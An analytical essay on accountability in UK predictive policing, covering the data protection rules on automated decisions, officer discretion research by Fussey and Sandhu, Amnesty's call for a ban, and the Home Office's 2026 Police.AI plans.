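Suppose a phone alert sends an officer to a side street, where the officer stops and searches a man who has done nothing wrong. The officer can blame the app, and the company that made it can blame the police records the app uses. The force can reply that the officer was free to ignore the alert. It is hard for the man to know which of them to complain about.

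Sandhu and Fussey discuss this problem mostly in endnotes. In one, they write that officers who respond automatically to prompts would break data protection law, because it requires "meaningful human interaction". The usual term is now meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who can and does change what the software proposes. Because officers planned to treat forecasts so differently, Sandhu and Fussey think the kind of scrutiny officers give them is increasingly important. They also mention a danger that the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson has raised in the United States. If the software suggests a stop that the law does not allow, an officer might use the software's supposed objectivity to justify the stop instead of refusing to make it.

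Fussey and Sandhu go no further than this, but their findings suggest two ways accountability could fail. If an officer follows every prompt without reviewing it, the force can truthfully tell the public that a human made the final decision, even though errors in the records still affect that decision. An officer who leaves the app on but quietly ignores it may be using better judgement, but nobody can check. A location log would show that the officer went somewhere else, but a supervisor could not tell whether the officer knew the forecast was wrong or just disliked the neighbourhood.

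Officers who accept 98 out of 100 prompts from the software may be reviewing good forecasts carefully or approving them without looking, so the rate of agreement alone would not show which. A force could learn more by including some deliberately bad forecasts in training and seeing how many officers object.

The plan to award points would make it harder for officers to disagree with the software. An officer with a good reason to be elsewhere would score nothing, and colleagues would see the lower total. Sandhu and Fussey take the scheme as a sign of how far its designers would go to replace officers' judgement, but they do not connect it with their point about the law, even though a force that scores officers on compliance can hardly present them as an independent check on the software.

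An officer's freedom to disagree with the software may not matter much on a 20-minute foot patrol. Sergeants have always told constables where to walk, and few people regard a constable's choice of street as a safeguard. But the Chief Inspector also wanted phones to show officers whom they should be dealing with, and in those cases the freedom to disagree protects the people shown.

### What the law requires

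Sandhu and Fussey make the law sound broader than it was. They cite "Section 3" of the Data Protection Act 2018, but the relevant rules were sections 49 and 50, in Part 3. Police could not take a "significant decision" based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on a person or otherwise significantly affected them. When a force took a solely automated decision that the law allowed, it had to tell the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask the force to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated, and the force had a month to respond.

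So the Act did not require human involvement in every algorithmic decision, and these two sections did not use the word "meaningful". Fussey and Sandhu write in their companion article that the Act required "significant" human intervention, but the Act uses "significant" to describe the decision, not the human's part in it.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells police in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that human intervention means carefully analysing the decision and considering all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who taps a screen to accept a job would not meet this standard.

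Most patrol prompts probably fall outside these rules. A forecast that one square has a high risk of burglary is not a decision about a particular person, and an officer walking through the square does not change anyone's legal position. If the officer then searches somebody, that is the officer's own decision and needs separate legal grounds. An officer could therefore follow every prompt from the Chief Inspector's app without breaking the rules on automated decisions, contrary to what Sandhu and Fussey's note implies. The rules matter more for software that scores people, but even there the ICO thought they would have few practical consequences, because police rarely made solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes.

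The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced sections 49 and 50 with new sections 50A to 50D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a force can no longer avoid the rules by having someone approve the software's output without thinking. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

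But Parliament also removed the general ban. Police may now make significant decisions about people by solely automated means if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about race or health, still need the person's explicit consent or legal authority.

An exemption also lets a force withhold the safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime, among other grounds. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the decision or the review, so only the force could judge whether the human involvement was meaningful.

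The 2025 Act is therefore stricter than the old one about what counts as human involvement, but more permissive about decisions made without it. It changes little for hotspot patrols, because they were probably never covered.

### Publishing the code is not enough

Sandhu and Fussey distinguish transparency, which lets people see how a system works, from accountability, which requires someone to explain a decision and correct it if it was wrong. Their example is a law that New York City enacted in early 2018. They say it required the city to publish the source code of any algorithm that a public body used to make decisions about citizens. Most of those citizens could not read the code, so publishing it would not necessarily make anyone accountable.

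The distinction is sound, but the law did not require this. New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) set up a task force to make recommendations within 18 months. It did not oblige the city to follow them, or to disclose anything that would interfere with law enforcement or reveal proprietary information. According to Greyerbiehl's *Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019), the original bill would have required agencies to publish source code. The council dropped that requirement after the city administration objected that it would violate contracts with vendors. Sandhu and Fussey seem to have described the bill as the council first considered it.

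The final text is in one way closer to what they wanted, because it covers accountability. The task force had to consider how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them, and what the city should do when a system harmed someone because of, for instance, their race. The task force could only give advice, which it did in a report in November 2019. Two months later, the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) told the council that the report contained little information on how the city used such systems.

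PredPol's designers published its formula, but a resident could read it and still not learn why officers keep coming to one street, or how to make them stop. Sandhu and Fussey point out that many British tools are fairly simple, and that companies' trade secrets are often a bigger obstacle to explaining them than technical complexity.

Britain has little transparency of either kind. The government has a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to complete it. Only two records from police forces had appeared by 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can review software's part in a decision if the force does not admit that it had one. West Midlands Police at first denied using AI after relying on a football match that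 Copilot had invented, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

### When officers interpret the rules

If the law seldom applies to patrol prompts and outsiders cannot see how forces use them, much depends on officers' judgement. In *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing* (2020), Fussey and Sandhu give reasons to be wary of relying on that judgement. They interviewed 57 people involved in digital surveillance in four major UK police forces between January 2017 and March 2019. Many of the rules these people worked under predated the technology, so officers had to decide for themselves how the rules applied. Fussey and Sandhu call this surveillance arbitration.

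A member of a social media monitoring unit said the rules for watching a suspect's house were "pretty clear", but that repeatedly checking the suspect's social media was more of a judgement call. Detectives often asked for everything about a suspect and their contacts. One analyst used lists of friends to confirm who a suspect was, but advised against passing the full lists to the detective. This protected people who were not under suspicion, but the protection depended on the analyst's own choice.

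Digital forensics officers, who extract evidence from seized phones and computers, worked to a national standard written for blood, saliva and DNA. They quite liked that it suited digital work poorly, because this gave them "space to develop our own approach". They also had to decide whether each email was confidential because it was between a client and a lawyer.

Speed made authorisation difficult in online child abuse investigations. Undercover officers used to approach a criminal group slowly enough for supervisors to authorise each step, but online an officer may have to decide at once. Police therefore have to anticipate many possible situations when they apply for authorisation, and may request more intrusive powers than the investigation turns out to need.

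Officers responded to the uncertainty in opposite ways. Some took unclear rules as permission. One who collected data from suspects' social media accounts said, "My job is to investigate, not to worry about privacy." A member of a digital forensics unit said, "I would break every rule if I could get the data I needed". The head of a gang unit described colleagues who used their home computers to search suspects' Facebook accounts, possibly illegally, and called them "ethical hackers".

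Other officers held back, though not always out of concern for people's rights. Some objected because their units could not analyse all the data that detectives asked for. Others feared getting into trouble. One officer wished there were court rulings to guide their decisions, "As long as it's not me that gets done of course!" Digital forensics officers noticed that detectives requesting a search wrote far more to justify it than to say what they were looking for, and called this "arse covering". Fussey and Sandhu conclude that officers behaved ethically more to protect themselves than to be fair.

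This evidence is about gathering data, not following forecasts, and the article does not give the number of officers who took each view. The apparent contradiction with the interviews on predictive policing, where officers were suspicious of technology, may be explained by officers mainly defending their freedom to decide, which a forecast restricts and access to someone's Facebook account extends.

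The findings weaken the assumption that discretion is a safeguard. Officers in the same four forces, facing similarly unclear rules, ranged from collecting everything they could to refusing searches that colleagues considered legal. How well a member of the public is protected therefore depends on which officer has the case. Officers who are cautious because they fear punishment may also become less cautious if that risk disappears.

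The same fear could lead officers to follow forecasts or to ignore them. If the app records every visit, an officer who skips a hotspot where someone is later stabbed will have to explain why, while an officer who follows a bad forecast can blame the app. Without a record, officers can safely ignore the forecast. Making officers write down their reasons would help supervisors, but the requests for digital searches suggest that some would write whatever protected them best.

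### Calls for a ban

Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 police forces had used tools to predict crime or profile people. Of the 33, 32 had used tools that assess places and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools lead to racial profiling and undermine the presumption of innocence. It called for a ban, a public register of the systems police use, and a right to challenge decisions based on them. The 4Front Project, a youth organisation, told Amnesty that police had stopped some of its members and told them they were on a database, but the young people did not know which one.

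Amnesty's category is broad enough to include a Greater Manchester gang database that, by Amnesty's own account, relies on suspicion or "perception", which is quite different from a statistical forecast. Amnesty's evidence of harm is also weaker than its language suggests. In Lambeth, where the Metropolitan Police had used a forecasting method, officers searched black people at more than four times the rate of white people. But the national ratio was also about four in Amnesty's figures for the year to March 2023 (24.5 searches per 1,000 black people and 5.9 per 1,000 white people). The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it provides no evidence that the software made the disparity worse.

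Amnesty also criticises a West Midlands tool for being wrong eight times out of ten. This is not obviously a bad result for a forecast of knife crime in a small area, because serious violence is rare. But it would be alarming if officers treated the forecast as grounds for suspecting whoever happened to be there.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the work of UK forces, replied in Computer Weekly's *UK police forces 'supercharging racism' with predictive policing*. Its spokesperson said the public would expect police to concentrate on "areas with the most reported crime", and called hotspot patrols the "bedrock of community policing". The council acknowledged the harm that stop and search can do, particularly to black people, and pointed to a plan under which forces must "explain or reform" racial disparities in their use of powers. The council defended hotspot policing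 in general but did not address the feedback loop.

The Home Office gave Computer Weekly no on-the-record response. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had described police use of such technology as "a new Wild West". The government largely rejected the committee's recommendations, saying that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed, and left forces to decide how best to use predictive models.

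Some of the people closest to the problem may not want an outright ban. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a one-day workshop on racial bias. Mixed groups rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All three groups that assessed hotspot mapping rated it medium, meaning that police could use it in specific contexts with rigorous checks. They accepted planning patrols this way, but objected to using arrest data and to treating more arrests as a goal in itself. Some hoped that forecasts would help other public services as well as the police.

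Participants objected most strongly to individual risk assessment. All four groups that rated it called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself, not to how police might carry it out. One group wrote that "bias issues are still baked into this". Some participants suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending, instead of predicting whether they would.

The examples in this part of the workshop were tools that estimate a known offender's risk of re-arrest, so the result may not apply equally to software that identifies people for patrols to look for. The organisers also recruited mostly through a police programme on race, and half the participants worked for the police, so this was not a survey of public opinion. Still, the split matches the difference in the harm a wrong forecast can do. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction and, according to Computer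 Weekly, bans some predictive systems that target individuals but not those that target places.

Participants were more willing to accept tools that give officers information than tools that might decide for them. When they discussed AI in police recruitment, they also worried that people propose human oversight without explaining how it would work.

### The government's plans

The government's 2026 plans meet the demand for a register more fully than the demand for review. The reforms in the Home Office's *From local to national* (2026) include a new national centre, Police.AI, to build and test AI for police forces. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that the department will spend £115 million on police AI over three years. A registry will list the AI that forces use and what they did to make sure it was reliable before using it. The public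 will be able to look up what AI their local force has, according to *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*.

PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, launched in June (IBTimes UK, *PoliceAI*, 2026). Its first-year priorities include large pilots of software that sorts and summarises digital evidence, according to *Launch of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing*. The Royal United Services Institute's *Police.AI* lists predictive analytics among the tools available to police, and warns that models trained on incomplete or incorrect data may find false patterns.

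In Sandhu and Fussey's terms, the registry is a transparency measure. A resident could learn from it that the local force forecasts burglary and how the software was tested. It would not show whether an officer followed a particular forecast or had a good reason not to, and it would not give the resident anyone to complain to.

In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty calls for "a named, accountable human" behind every decision that AI assists, a traceable record of how police reached it, and a right for those affected to know about it and challenge it. This is much closer to accountability, but it matters who is named. A constable who alone answers for ignoring a forecast has good reason to follow every one, so the commander who chose the software and decided how officers should use it would have to answer for it too.
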